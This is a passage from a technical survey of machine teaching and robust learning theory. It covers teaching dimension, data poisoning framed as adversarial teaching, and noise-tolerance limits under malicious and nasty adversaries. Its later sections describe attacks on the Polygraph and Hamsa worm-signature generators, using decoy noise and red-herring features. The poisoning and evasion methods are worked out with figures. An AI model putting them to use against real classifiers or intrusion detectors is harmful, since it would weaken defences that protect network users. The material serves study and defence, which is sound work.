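These savings depend on the examples coming from someone who keeps to the agreement. Suppose the teacher and learner agree that showing one clean machine means "the network is clean". An adversary who chooses the examples but cannot alter their labels can wait until a machine is infected and then show a clean one. The learner wrongly concludes that the network is clean, even though the label is correct. Showing the other 998 clean machines would not change this conclusion, because the safeguard against collusion requires the learner to keep its answer as long as every new example fits it.

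If the labels are correct, an adversary can keep the cautious learner undecided but cannot lead it to a wrong rule. The target fits every correctly labelled example, so the learner never discards it. After seeing 999 clean machines, for example, it still has two rules left, "clean" and "the last machine is infected". The teaching dimension is therefore the fewest correctly labelled examples from which a learner can identify the target exactly without trusting whoever picked them. For this class it is 1,000, compared with one for a learner that does trust them.

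The learner also assumed that the network was clean when the examples were random, and that was safe. If the infected machine makes up 30% of the test cases, 20 random draws will all miss it less than once in a thousand attempts. But an adversary can leave it out every time, and the learner's error is then 30%.

*Identifiability and Order-Dimension Limits of In-Context Learning on Partial Orders* (2026) measures the same kind of saving for learning from labelled examples in a prompt, as language models do. For instance, a learner might have to find the dependencies among 10 tasks, where each example is an ordered pair of tasks labelled by whether the first must come before the second. If no task depends on any other, the learner needs a negative label for each of the 90 ordered pairs unless it can assume that the prompt lists every direct dependency. In that case it needs no labels, because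 an empty list means there are no dependencies.

### Teaching and poisoning as one optimisation problem

Most learning programs neither wait until a single rule remains nor make agreements with a teacher. They apply a fixed procedure that turns any dataset into one rule. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat machine teaching as an optimisation problem. Write A(D) for the rule that learner A outputs when it trains on dataset D. The teacher's problem is to

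minimise cost(D) subject to A(D) = the chosen rule.

The problem has two levels, because the learner usually solves its own optimisation problem to reach A(D), and the teacher has to anticipate the result. The classic teaching dimension is the special case where A is the cautious learner and the teacher minimises the number of examples. A teacher can also fix a budget and get the learner as close to the chosen rule as the budget allows. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) uses this version for people who teach a robot by demonstrating a task.

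A teacher who knows the learner's training procedure can use far fewer examples. A support vector machine places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, so the teacher can convey the desired boundary with two points that mirror each other across it. Two points are enough in any number of dimensions, even though the VC dimension of such boundaries is one more than the number of dimensions.

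The formula allows the chosen rule to differ from the target. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, credit Mei and Zhu (2015) with treating data poisoning as a form of machine teaching in which the teacher is a hacking algorithm. Zhu and colleagues also present poisoning as a special case of machine teaching. The attacker chooses a harmful rule, such as a spam filter with its threshold in the wrong place. The cost measures how much the attacker alters an existing dataset, because larger changes are easier to detect.

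Correct labels cannot lead the cautious learner to a wrong rule, so an attack that uses only correctly labelled examples has to exploit how a learner chooses among the rules that fit them.

*Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset* (Ma, Nowak and colleagues, 2018) analyses a learner that places a threshold halfway between the largest negative example and the smallest positive example it has seen. Inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the true threshold is 0. Suppose the full sample has negatives at −0.8, −0.5, −0.3 and −0.1 and positives at 0.04, 0.29, 0.6 and 0.9, and a teacher or an attacker can choose which of these examples the learner sees.

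| Who selects | Examples the learner sees | Learned threshold | Inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | all eight | −0.03 | 1.5% |
| Helpful teacher | −0.3 and 0.29 | −0.005 | 0.25% |
| Attacker | −0.1 and 0.9 | 0.4 | 20% |

The teacher and the attacker both choose which correctly labelled examples the learner sees, but they have different goals. Ma and colleagues proved that the learner's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n² when the teacher picks the most symmetric pair from n random examples, compared with 1/n when the learner uses them all. More data does not protect the learner from an attacker, because a large sample contains a negative just below 0 and a positive just below 1. Given only those two, the learner sets its threshold at their midpoint, near 0.5, and misclassifies about 25% of inputs. An attacker who may remove every negative does more damage, because this learner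 then labels everything positive and is wrong half the time.

These attacks work by withholding examples. If the attacker could only add correctly labelled examples to the eight, the threshold would stay between −0.1 and 0.04, and the error could not exceed 5%.

### What the teacher or attacker must know

The attack in the table relies on the learner using the midpoint. A learner that sets its threshold at the largest negative example it has seen would output −0.1 from the same two examples and misclassify only 5% of inputs. To harm that learner, the attacker would keep −0.8 and any positive example, which gives a 40% error.

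A well-meaning teacher can fail for the same reason. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that fits a line y = θx by ridge regression, which pulls its estimate of θ towards zero with strength λ. From one example (x, y), the learner outputs xy/(x²+λ). A teacher who wants θ = 1 and believes that λ = 1 shows the learner x = 1 and y = 2, exaggerating y to offset the pull. If λ is really 2, the learner outputs 2/3. A learner that knows about the teacher's mistake can correct the error by changing y to 3, which gives 1.

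Some of a teacher's errors about the learner do more harm than others. Devidze and colleagues study a learner that starts with a score for each rule, lowers the score each time an example contradicts the rule, and then picks a rule with probability proportional to its score. If the teacher's estimates of the starting scores are off by up to 20% in either direction, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times what the teacher intended. Misjudging how sharply the learner lowers a score does more harm, because on some tasks it leaves an error of one half or more. In their experiments, such failures came mainly from the teacher misjudging when to stop. They suggest that the teacher check the learner's progress instead of predicting it.

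Checking datasets also helps a teacher who doesn't know the learning procedure. Zhu and colleagues describe a teacher who treats the learner as a black box, tries out datasets and observes how well each one works. An attacker who can query the trained classifier can do the same. Finding an optimal dataset is NP-hard even in some simple cases where the learner is known, but an attacker may settle for one that is good enough.

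Most of this theory assumes that the learner correctly works out which rules fit the examples. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) drops this assumption and studies teaching sets that lead an error-prone learner to an approximately correct rule with high probability. The paper also compares its models with how large language models behave in a small set of teaching sessions.

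## An adversary who corrupts a fraction of the data

The attackers in the previous section chose every example the learner saw. More often an adversary controls only part of the data, as when a spammer writes some of the messages that a filter trains on. Valiant introduced a model of this, called malicious noise, in 1985, a year after PAC learning. With probability 1−η, each training example is random and correctly labelled. With probability η, an adversary chooses both the example and its label. The adversary knows the target, the distribution and everything the learner has done so far. The learner does not know which examples came from the adversary, and its error is measured only on clean random examples.

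Kearns and Li meant their model to cover accidental errors as well as deliberate ones. Faulty equipment can garble data unpredictably, and a guarantee against the worst possible errors covers any errors the equipment makes. But such a guarantee is only possible at low noise rates. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the noise rate η reaches ε/(1+ε), which is slightly less than ε.

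### Two targets that produce the same data

Kearns and Li's proof constructs two situations that require different answers but give the learner identical data. It works for almost any class, and conjunctions are a convenient example. Suppose the target is either "contains A" or "contains B", and let ε = 0.1. In their version of the model, the learner can request a positive or a negative example, and its error must be below ε on each kind.

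If the target is "contains A", let 90% of the true positives contain both strings and 10% contain only A. Whenever the adversary gets to answer a request for a positive, it returns a message that contains only B. If the target is "contains B", the two strings swap roles. At η = 1/11, or about 0.0909, requests for positives return these messages:

| Message returned as positive | Target is "contains A" | Target is "contains B" |
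|---|---|---|
| Contains only A | 10/11 × 0.1 = 0.0909 (honest) | 0.0909 (adversary) |
| Contains both | 10/11 × 0.9 = 0.8182 (honest) | 10/11 × 0.9 = 0.8182 (honest) |
| Contains only B | 0.0909 (adversary) | 10/11 × 0.1 = 0.0909 (honest) |

The probabilities match in every row because honest single-string messages appear with probability (1−η)ε and false ones with probability η, and these are equal when η = ε/(1+ε). Requests for negatives match in the same way, with messages that contain neither string replacing those that contain both.

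These probabilities are the same under both targets, so estimating them more precisely with more data cannot help the learner choose between the targets. To get its error below 10%, the learner has to accept messages with only A if the target is "contains A", and reject them if the target is "contains B". Any procedure therefore fails at least half the time under one of the two targets. If the noise rate is above 1/11, the adversary can produce the same data by behaving honestly some of the time.

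Random label noise at the same rate would do little harm here. It would flip one label in eleven on every kind of message, so messages with only A would still usually have the right label. The adversary puts all its false examples on the messages that distinguish the two targets. Only 9% of the data is false, but half of the single-string messages labelled positive are false, so those labels carry no information. All of the adversary's messages in this construction have wrong labels, so the proof does not apply to an adversary who must label correctly.

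Learning is possible just below the limit, but it takes many examples. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples when the noise rate is Δ below ε/(1+ε). For ε = 0.1 and the 403-feature conjunctions of the first section, that is about 41,000 examples when Δ is 0.01 and about 500,000 when Δ is 0.001, ignoring constant factors.

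### Learning from positive examples alone

The conjunction learner in the first section uses only positive examples. Kearns and Li showed that the limit ε/(1+ε) applies to such learners even when the labeling errors are purely random.

Under random label noise, a request for a positive returns a random negative with probability η. Suppose the target is "contains A" and all the negative messages that nature produces contain only B. Every mislabelled negative then contains only B, as the adversary's did, so random noise produces the first column of the table. If the target is "contains B" and all negatives contain only A, random noise produces the second column. A learner that also asks for negatives can easily tell the two targets apart, because ten in eleven of the examples it receives as negatives contain only B under the first target and only A under the second. With both positive and negative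 examples, conjunctions are learnable at any random noise rate below one half.

With many features, a learner that sees only positives tolerates far less noise. Suppose the target requires a single string out of 403. Most positives contain all 403 strings, but a fraction ε each lack one string that the target does not require. False examples lack the required string. At a suitable noise rate, the learner sees 403 kinds of message, each lacking a different string and all equally frequent, and only one kind is false. The learner cannot tell which kind to reject, and rejecting all of them would exceed its error limit on positives. Kearns and Li derive a noise tolerance below ε/402 for this case, provided the learner must succeed with probability above 402/403. For ε = 0.05, that is about one false example in 8,000. The bound holds for both malicious and random noise.

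### Adversaries who choose what to corrupt

Under malicious noise, the adversary can replace only a randomly selected set of examples. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) removes this restriction. A nasty adversary looks at the whole clean sample and then chooses which examples to replace, as long as the number replaced has the same distribution as if each example were corrupted independently with probability η. It can therefore delete the most informative examples as well as insert false ones.

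Under adversarial label noise, the adversary can change only the labels, so the examples keep their natural distribution. The adversary decides in advance which labels to change, subject to a total probability of at most η. This is essentially the agnostic setting, where researchers measure error against either the noisy labels or the target. An ERM's error is close to η against the noisy labels but can be about 2η against the target, which is the measure that matters if the changed labels are false.

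This happens because the adversary can make a wrong rule fit the data better than the target, as in the earlier example of chosen label flips. Suppose a wrong rule has error e, and a malicious adversary supplies only examples that contradict the target and fit this rule. The target then disagrees with a fraction η of the data and the wrong rule with a fraction (1−η)e, so the wrong rule fits better whenever e is below η/(1−η).

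A nasty adversary can do more damage by replacing examples that the wrong rule misclassifies. Each replacement removes one of the wrong rule's disagreements with the data and adds one for the target. The wrong rule then disagrees with a fraction e−η of the data and the target with a fraction η, so the wrong rule fits better whenever e is below 2η. Flipping the labels of those examples changes both fractions in the same way, so adversarial label noise gives the same 2η threshold.

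These are the worst errors of an ERM with plenty of data, and no learner can improve on them if its rule must always give the same answer to the same message. A rule that may toss a coin can do better. In the example with strings A and B, a rule that tosses a coin for each message that contains just one of the strings is wrong on half of those messages, so its error is 5% under either target, instead of 10% under one of them. The example shows that the limit ε/(1+ε) does not hold for rules that toss coins, although Kearns and Li remarked that their results do.

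Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, established the best achievable errors for randomised rules. At η = 0.05 and with unlimited data, they compare as follows:

| Noise | Best error of a deterministic rule | Best error of a randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | tends to 0 | tends to 0 |
| Malicious | η/(1−η) = 0.053 | half of that, 0.026 |
| Adversarial label noise | 2η = 0.10 | η = 0.05 |
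| Nasty, unknown distribution | 2η = 0.10 | 1.5η = 0.075 |
| Nasty, known distribution | 2η = 0.10 | η = 0.05 |

For malicious noise, researchers had known since 1999 that no randomised rule could beat an error of half η/(1−η), but with a reasonable amount of data they could only reach six sevenths of η/(1−η). Blanc's learner closes the gap with about d/ε² examples, where ε is now the excess over the best possible error. It keeps a weighted average of rules from the class and converts this into a probability of answering "positive" for each message. It repeatedly looks for the rule that, if it were the target, would make these predictions look worst, and shifts the average towards that rule. An ERM can carry out each search, and about 1/ε searches are enough.

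Knowing the distribution helps against nasty noise because the learner can notice when some kinds of example appear too often. A clean unlabelled sample is enough for this, so the learner doesn't need a full description of the distribution. Trustworthy unlabelled data is therefore useful for detecting corruption, as well as being cheap.

Randomised rules have an advantage only when some examples are "heavy", meaning so common that they appear repeatedly in the data. The proof that deterministic rules cannot beat 2η uses two targets that disagree only on one heavy example. Blanc shows that when no example is heavy, a learner can fix each random choice in advance and obtain a deterministic rule with about the same error. The higher error figures for deterministic rules are therefore too pessimistic for data that seldom repeat exactly, such as continuous measurements.

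### What a fast learner can tolerate

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) reaches an error of order η, the noise rate, under malicious and nasty noise for any class with a finite VC dimension. But ERM is NP-hard even for conjunctions, and polynomial-time learners usually tolerate less noise.

Kearns and Li give a general method for making a fast learner robust. It runs the learner on many small samples, at least one of which may contain no false examples, and then keeps the rule that agrees best with a larger noisy sample. Suppose the learner needs 1,000 clean examples and the noise rate is 0.69%. A sample of 1,000 is entirely clean about once in 1,000 attempts, so 5,000 runs will almost certainly include a clean one. At a noise rate of 5%, the chance of a clean sample is below 10⁻²², and the method is useless. Since a learner needs at least about d/ε clean examples, this method tolerates a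 noise rate of roughly ε/d, up to a logarithmic factor.

For some classes, a fast learner can come much closer to the limit without assuming anything about the distribution. One such class consists of rules that depend only on how many features are present. For each number of features, the learner counts the positive and negative examples it has seen and predicts the majority label. Each of its disagreements with the data can be matched to a different false example, so the disagreements cannot outnumber the adversary's false examples. Kearns and Li proved that this learner tolerates a noise rate of ε/8.

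They also improved the tolerance for conjunctions that require at most k strings, from about ε/N with N features to about ε/k, again up to logarithmic factors. Requiring a string rejects every message that lacks it, so the learner needs a small set of strings that together reject nearly all the negatives, which it builds greedily. To reach a tolerance close to ε, a fast learner that outputs conjunctions would need a method that approximates set cover, a standard NP-hard problem, better than the greedy one does.

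### Halfspaces and outlier removal

Progress on halfspaces came from assuming more about the clean examples. Without such assumptions, fast learners for halfspaces in N dimensions tolerate a corruption rate of only about ε/N. *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) first considers examples spread evenly over a sphere, with a target boundary through its centre. A simple learner multiplies each example by its label, +1 or −1, and averages the results to get a vector roughly perpendicular to the target boundary.

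False examples shift this average most when they all point the same way, but that also makes them easier to detect. With 10,000 dimensions and examples of length 1, the average squared distance of clean examples from the centre along any one direction is 0.0001. If 5% of the data consists of false examples pointing in one direction, the figure for that direction rises to about 0.05. The learner finds the direction of greatest spread and, if the spread is suspiciously large, removes every example that lies far out in that direction. It repeats this until no direction has such a large spread. Klivans and colleagues proved that each round removes many false examples and few clean ones, and that the remaining false examples are too scattered to move the average much. Their learner tolerates noise of order ε²/log(N/ε), which falls only slowly as the number of dimensions N grows.

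They extended the method to isotropic log-concave distributions, which include the standard Gaussian and, after rescaling, the uniform distribution over any convex shape. "Isotropic" means the data has mean zero and the same spread in every direction, with no correlation between directions. "Log-concave" means the logarithm of the density is a concave function, which makes extreme values very rare. A single average is not accurate enough for such data, so the learner combines several, and the corruption rate it can tolerate falls to order ε³/log²(N/ε).

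*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) raised the tolerable fraction of corrupted data to a constant times the target error ε. Its algorithm works in rounds. Once the current boundary is roughly right, the remaining candidates lie close to it and differ from it mostly in a narrow band around it. Each round therefore uses only examples inside the band to find a better boundary, then narrows the band by a constant factor. Because the band contains a small share of the clean data, a boundary that is moderately accurate inside it is enough to reduce the overall error.

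The adversary can place all its false examples in the band. If the band holds 1% of the clean data and η is 0.1%, about 9% of the examples in the band are false. The final band holds roughly an ε fraction of the data, so false examples remain a minority in every round if η is a small enough multiple of ε.

In each round, the learner minimises the hinge loss, a penalty that grows with an example's distance on the wrong side of the boundary. One false example placed far enough away could outweigh thousands of clean ones. To prevent this, the learner gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 so that, in directions nearly perpendicular to the current boundary, the weighted data varies no more than clean data would. The band is thin in those directions, so clean examples vary little and an extreme false example stands out. Awasthi and colleagues call this soft outlier removal, because it reduces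 the influence of suspicious examples without deciding which to delete.

A variant of Kearns and Li's construction works even for examples spread evenly over a sphere, so a tolerance of order ε is the best possible, up to a constant factor, for this family of distributions. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) exceeds that limit by also assuming that there is a margin around the target boundary and that the clean examples come from a mixture of at most 64 log-concave distributions. Almost every example then has many clean neighbours at a similar distance from any candidate boundary, and the adversary has too few examples to outweigh them. These assumptions exclude the rare messages that the construction with two targets needed, whose labels the adversary could cancel out.

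Shen's noise tolerance does not shrink with ε, so the learner can reach a very small error at a fixed noise rate. But the proven rate is 1/2³², or about one false example in four billion, which is far too low to be useful in practice. For a target error of 1%, the ordinary limit ε/(1+ε) is more than 40 million times higher. Shen made little effort to improve the constant and notes that the method cannot bring it near one half. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) applies the same kind of weighting to halfspaces that use only k of the N features. The number of examples it needs grows with k² but only with a power of log N.

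### Is nasty noise harder for a fast learner?

When computing time is unlimited, nasty noise roughly doubles the lowest error a deterministic rule can achieve. In work first released in November 2025 and revised in 2026, Blanc and colleagues found that the noise's effect on a fast learner depends on whether the learner has to succeed under every distribution or only one fixed distribution.

If a fast learner tolerates malicious noise under every distribution, another fast learner can tolerate nasty noise at the same noise rate. A nasty adversary in effect removes a fraction η of the clean examples and adds the same number of false ones. The original learner already tolerates the additions. It can also handle the removals, because they leave a sample that resembles clean data from a different distribution, and it works under every distribution. But its guarantee then applies to the altered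 distribution, so it may also be wrong on the missing fraction η. An error of ε under malicious noise therefore becomes about ε(1−η) + η under nasty noise. With η = 0.05 and the best deterministic error of 0.053, this gives 0.10, which matches the limit of 2η. Blanc's later results on randomised rules show that no general conversion can have a smaller overhead.

The conversion also has to deal with a loss of independence. With random data, a learner that succeeds only half the time can train on several separate parts of the data and use another part to pick the best result. A nasty adversary sees all the parts before corrupting any of them, so they are no longer independent and this method can fail. Blanc and colleagues found another way to raise the success rate, which works against nasty noise.

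For a fixed distribution, the malicious noise rate that a fast learner can tolerate can exceed the tolerable nasty noise rate by any ratio. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography requires them. For any ratio, say 100, there is a class that a fast learner can learn accurately at some malicious noise rate η, but no fast learner can reach even 51% accuracy on it at a nasty noise rate of η/100.

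Each target in this class contains a secret key. The labels of some examples, which make up the key side, spell out an encoded version of the key, with each bit repeated in many examples. The labels of all the other examples look random to anyone who does not have the key. A malicious adversary cannot delete honest examples from the key side, but it can add copies of them with the opposite label. When both labels appear for one bit, that bit is unreliable, so the learner treats it as missing. The learner then uses the encoding to recover a short list of possible keys from the remaining bits and tests each key on the other examples.

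A nasty adversary can replace the honest examples, so the learner sees only the false value of a bit and has no reason to doubt it. Because the encoded keys contain very few 1s, the adversary can change every 1 to 0 with few replacements, and the learner sees a string of zeros whatever the key was. The class is artificial, and Blanc and colleagues leave open whether any natural class shows a similar gap.

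The learner in this construction gains its advantage by noticing contradictions. Many learners ignore them, so adding the same example twice, once with each label, never changes their output. Learners that rely only on correlations between labels and properties of the examples behave this way, because the two copies contribute +g(x) and −g(x) to the correlation with a property g and cancel out. For learners that ignore contradictions, the gap between malicious and nasty noise is at most a factor of two. One nasty replacement removes an honest example and adds a false one. A malicious adversary can achieve the same effect by adding two examples, the false one and another that cancels the honest example by contradicting it. So if such a learner tolerates malicious noise at 10%, a fast learner exists for nasty noise at any rate below 5%. If one-way functions exist, no conversion can improve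 on this factor of two for all such learners.

### Adversaries who see the sample

A nasty adversary is adaptive, and part of its power comes from inspecting the sample before corrupting it. An oblivious adversary, such as the one in adversarial label noise, can only alter the distribution from which the sample is then drawn.

Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant showed that the difference between oblivious and adaptive adversaries often matters little. For a broad range of statistical tasks, they convert a method that withstands an oblivious adversary into one that withstands an adaptive adversary. The new method collects a larger dataset and runs the original method on a random subset, so the adversary must corrupt the data before it knows which examples will be used. The larger dataset's size grows with the logarithm of the number of possible examples.

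When that number is infinite, the conversion can fail completely. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, study learners that estimate an unknown distribution instead of learning a classifier. Earlier work had shown that any class of distributions learnable from clean data is also learnable when an oblivious adversary adds points. Lechner and colleagues constructed a class that is learnable from clean data, but for which no learner facing an adaptive adversary can keep its error within a constant multiple of the fraction of points added, even with unlimited data.

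Their adversary imitates deletions by adding points. Suppose that deleting a few points from a sample of distribution P would make it look like a sample of distribution Q. An adversary who can only add points can start with a sample of Q and add the kind of points that the deletion would have removed, so that the result looks like a sample of P. The adversary has to see the sample to choose convincing points.

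Such a complete failure cannot happen when the class of classifiers has finite VC dimension. An ERM has an error of about 2η against a nasty adversary, even though the adversary is adaptive and there may be infinitely many possible examples. If we ignore computing time, seeing the sample lets the adversary increase the learner's error by at most a constant factor.

### When most of the data is corrupt

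Under malicious noise, the lowest error that a deterministic rule can guarantee is η/(1−η), which reaches 1 at η = 0.5. At that noise rate, the best randomised rule does no better than tossing a coin for every message. Suppose that only a quarter of the messages are honest and follow the target "contains A". An adversary who controls the rest can make a second quarter follow "contains B", a third quarter "contains C" and the last quarter "contains D". If the adversary imitates the honest messages well enough, the learner cannot tell from the data which quarter is honest.

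The learner can still narrow the answer down to four rules. *Learning from Untrusted Data*, by Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant (2017), studies this weaker goal, called list-decodable learning. The learner outputs a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. If a fraction α of the data is uncorrupted, the list may need about 1/α entries, because the adversary can create that many equally plausible groups. The paper gives efficient algorithms for a range of estimation problems, including finding the mean of a distribution with bounded spread.

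Later work showed that short lists are not always possible. In *List-decodable Linear Regression*, Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019) showed how to fit a linear formula when most of the data is false. Their algorithm returns a list whose length is proportional to 1/α, but requires that the honest examples not cluster too closely around any flat surface through the origin. They proved that some such condition is necessary for a short list, even with unlimited computing time.

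The learner can then use a small trusted sample to pick the right answer from the list. In the example with four rules, the formula for finite classes from the first section gives about 120 trusted examples for an error of 5% with probability 99%, compared with 5,700 for choosing among all the 403-feature conjunctions. Charikar and his co-authors called this the semi-verified model. The untrusted data rules out most of the possibilities, but the final choice depends entirely on the trusted examples, so the adversary must have no influence over them.

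## Correctly labelled attacks on learned worm signatures

Every guarantee in the previous section requires some honest examples. A defence against internet worms may have no honest positive examples, because whoever writes the worm also writes every infection attempt that the learner sees.

### How Polygraph learned a signature

Network security systems search incoming traffic for signatures, which are patterns that identify a known attack. In the early 2000s, experts usually wrote these by hand, hours or days after a new worm appeared. The first systems to generate signatures automatically looked for one long string that all copies of a worm shared. A polymorphic worm evades them by encrypting each copy of itself differently.

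However, a worm cannot vary every part of its attack. In *Polygraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2005) examined more than fifteen software vulnerabilities and found that nearly all could be exploited only by requests containing certain fixed strings. Some are protocol keywords that lead the server to its faulty code, and others are parts of a memory address. Each string is short and may also occur in normal traffic, so a reliable signature has to combine several.

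Their system, Polygraph, learns such combinations from two pools of network requests. A separate classifier, which may be slow or inaccurate, puts likely worm samples in a suspicious pool and everything else in an innocuous pool. Polygraph can then produce three kinds of signature:

- A conjunction signature flags a request that contains every string in a set.
- A token-subsequence signature also requires the strings to appear in a particular order.
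- A Bayes signature gives each string a score and flags a request whose total exceeds a threshold.

The conjunction learner from the first section keeps every string that all the suspicious samples share. When the labels are correct, its only mistake is to miss a worm, which happens when its rule still requires a string that the worm does not need.

In tests with a single worm, Polygraph found the correct signature whenever it had at least three samples. Two samples were too few, because they also shared some strings by chance. For a worm that attacked web servers, the best single string flagged 0.008% of normal requests, the conjunction of strings flagged 0.0024%, and the ordered version flagged 0.0008%.

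Polygraph's designers expected some normal requests to end up in the suspicious pool. A single one could make the conjunction learner delete the strings that identify the worm, so Polygraph first groups similar samples. It starts with each sample in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose joint signature would flag the fewest innocuous requests. It stops when any further merge would produce a signature that flags too many. Randomly chosen normal requests have little in common with the worm, so the worm samples end up together. The Bayes learner needs no clustering and caught every worm until normal requests made up more than 80% of the suspicious pool.

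### Noise designed to mislead

That tolerance applied only to accidental noise. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) considered a worm that sends a harmless decoy with each real infection attempt. Both requests come from the same machine at about the same time, so a classifier that sorts traffic by source puts both in the suspicious pool and mislabels the decoy.

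Each decoy shares some random strings with the worm copy it accompanies but lacks the strings the exploit needs. The random strings are rarer in normal traffic than the necessary ones. Polygraph therefore merges each worm copy with its own decoy instead of with the other copies. The resulting signature describes only one copy and fails to match later ones.

*Hamsa* (Li, Sanghi and colleagues, 2006) gives an example in which 1% noise is enough to mislead Polygraph's clustering. Suppose an exploit needs three strings, and the worm has three variants that each add their own four extra strings. All these strings are equally common in normal traffic. The suspicious pool contains 99 copies of each variant and, for each variant, one normal request with the same four extra strings. Four strings occur together less often than three, so Polygraph merges each variant with the matching normal request.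 It ends with three signatures, none of which contains the strings the exploit needs.

Perdisci and colleagues misled the Bayes learner in a different way. Their decoys contained many overlapping fragments of a phrase found in roughly 5% to 20% of normal requests, such as the name of a web browser. The learner gave each fragment its own score, as if it were separate evidence of a worm. A normal request containing the whole phrase matched every fragment, so it could score higher than the worm. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm then blocked those requests too.

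The researchers tested the attack on their own version of Polygraph because the original software was not public. With one decoy per worm copy, which made half of the suspicious pool noise, all three kinds of signature failed together in 44% of trials with one pair of phrases and in 20% with another. With two decoys per copy, the figures rose to 62% and 85%. In one test of the Bayes learner, the highest threshold that still caught the worm also flagged about 12% of normal requests.

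Better labels would stop this attack. A defender can run the vulnerable server under close monitoring and label a request as a worm only if it takes control of the software. This is too slow for screening all traffic but fast enough for labelling training data. Newsome, Karp and Song accepted this solution in their 2006 paper and asked whether Polygraph would be safe with correct labels.

### Red herrings in the worm samples

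Newsome and colleagues found that it would not. Their "delusive" adversary sends only real worm samples, all correctly labelled, but adds spurious features to them. They called these features red herrings and used them in two attacks on the conjunction learner. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) later applied the word "delusive" to attacks that alter the features of training examples and leave the labels correct.

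In the randomised attack, the adversary chooses α spurious features and includes each one in any given worm sample with probability p. A particular feature appears in all of the first s samples with probability p^s, so the learned rule requires about αp^s spurious features. A new worm sample contains all of them with probability p^(αp^s). The miss rate, meaning the fraction of new worm samples that the rule fails to flag, is therefore

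1 − p^(αp^s).

With α = 400, p = 0.995 and s = 100, the rule requires about 242 spurious features and misses 70% of new samples. The first section uses the same α and p to show how a conjunction learner can fail on correctly labelled data.

The adversary has to compromise on p. If p is low, few spurious features survive in the rule. If p is very high, many survive, but nearly every new sample contains them. The miss rate after s samples is highest at p = e^(−1/s), when about 37% of the features survive. The formula gives these miss rates for 400 features:

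| p | After 10 samples | After 100 | After 500 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | almost 100% | 0.1% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.995 | 85% | 70% | 15% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 33% | 30% | 22% | 14% |

A low p is best for an adversary who wants to spread the worm before the learner has much data, while a high p keeps the rule inaccurate for longer. Newsome and colleagues built the attack into a working exploit and tested the learned signatures on 1,000 new samples each time. The measured miss rates agreed with the formula.

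In the dropped-feature attack, every worm sample at first contains all α spurious features, so the learned rule requires all of them. The adversary then leaves one out. The rule misses every new sample until the learner trains on one of them and deletes that feature. The adversary then leaves out another. If the learner updates its rule after every sample, the miss rate stays at 100% until it has trained on α of these samples, then falls to zero.

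This attack does more damage but is harder to carry out, because the adversary has to find out when a new signature is in use, which the randomised attack doesn't require. Dropping a feature too early wastes it, but dropping it late does the attack little harm.

Newsome and colleagues partly anticipated such attacks when they introduced Polygraph in 2005. They described a red herring attack, in which a worm stops including certain strings over time. They also tested a worm whose filler bytes took only two values, so that samples shared more strings by chance. The conjunction learner needed more samples for this worm than before, but the Bayes learner did not.

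Clustering does not help against either attack. Suppose one cluster of worm samples shares spurious features 1, 2 and 3, and another shares 2, 3 and 4. Merging the clusters gives a signature that requires only features 2 and 3. Keeping them separate gives two signatures that each require an extra feature, so together they may catch fewer worms than the merged signature, but never more.

### Why Hamsa missed fewer worms

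Hamsa, a rival system, builds its signature one string at a time. At each step, it adds the string that covers the most suspicious samples while keeping the signature's matches with normal traffic below a preset limit. It stops once the signature is rare enough in normal traffic, whereas Polygraph keeps every shared string.

After 100 samples of the randomised attack with α = 400 and p = 0.995, Hamsa missed 5% of new worm samples and Polygraph missed 70%. A new sample lacks any given spurious feature with probability 0.005, so a signature that required about ten of the surviving spurious features would miss 5% of samples. Polygraph's rule requires about 242 of them.

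Hamsa also has a proven limit on the share of worm samples in the suspicious pool that its signature misses, provided that the strings the exploit needs are sufficiently rare in normal traffic. The limit is 3.9% if normal requests make up 10% of the pool, 8.75% if they make up 20%, and zero if there are none. But as Newsome and colleagues point out, the limit covers only samples already in the pool. A signature can match all of those and still miss later ones, as happened in the randomised attack.

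The dropped-feature attack is less effective against Hamsa because the adversary may not know which of several equally common spurious features the signature uses. An adversary who can also put false samples in the suspicious pool can influence that choice by making some spurious features more common than others, and can then predict which feature to drop next. With m false samples, the adversary can force the learner to revise its signature up to m times. Unlike the attack on Polygraph, this version requires false labels.

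### A simulated outbreak

A delay of a few hundred samples matters because the worm keeps spreading while the learner collects them. Newsome and colleagues estimated the effect for a worm that contacts internet addresses at random. In their model, one million of about 4.3 billion addresses belong to vulnerable machines, and 1,000 report worm samples to the learner. They assumed that the learner labels each sample correctly and that every machine receives the updated signature instantly, which is far faster than a real system could deliver it.

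The worm contacts an average of 4.3 million addresses between one sample and the next, so it has about a one in 1,000 chance of reaching any particular vulnerable machine in that time. If the current signature misses every worm, the worm infects about 0.1% of the remaining uninfected machines for each new sample the defender gets.

| Worm | Machines infected | Share of vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|
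| Polymorphic, with no spurious features | 4,990 | 0.499% |
| Randomised attack, α = 400 and p = 0.999 | 305,000 | 30.5% |
| Dropped-feature attack, α = 400 | 330,000 | 33.0% |

The ordinary polymorphic worm infects few machines because the model assumes that the learner needs only five samples to find the correct signature. (The paper gives this worm's share as ".0499%", which is a misprint.)

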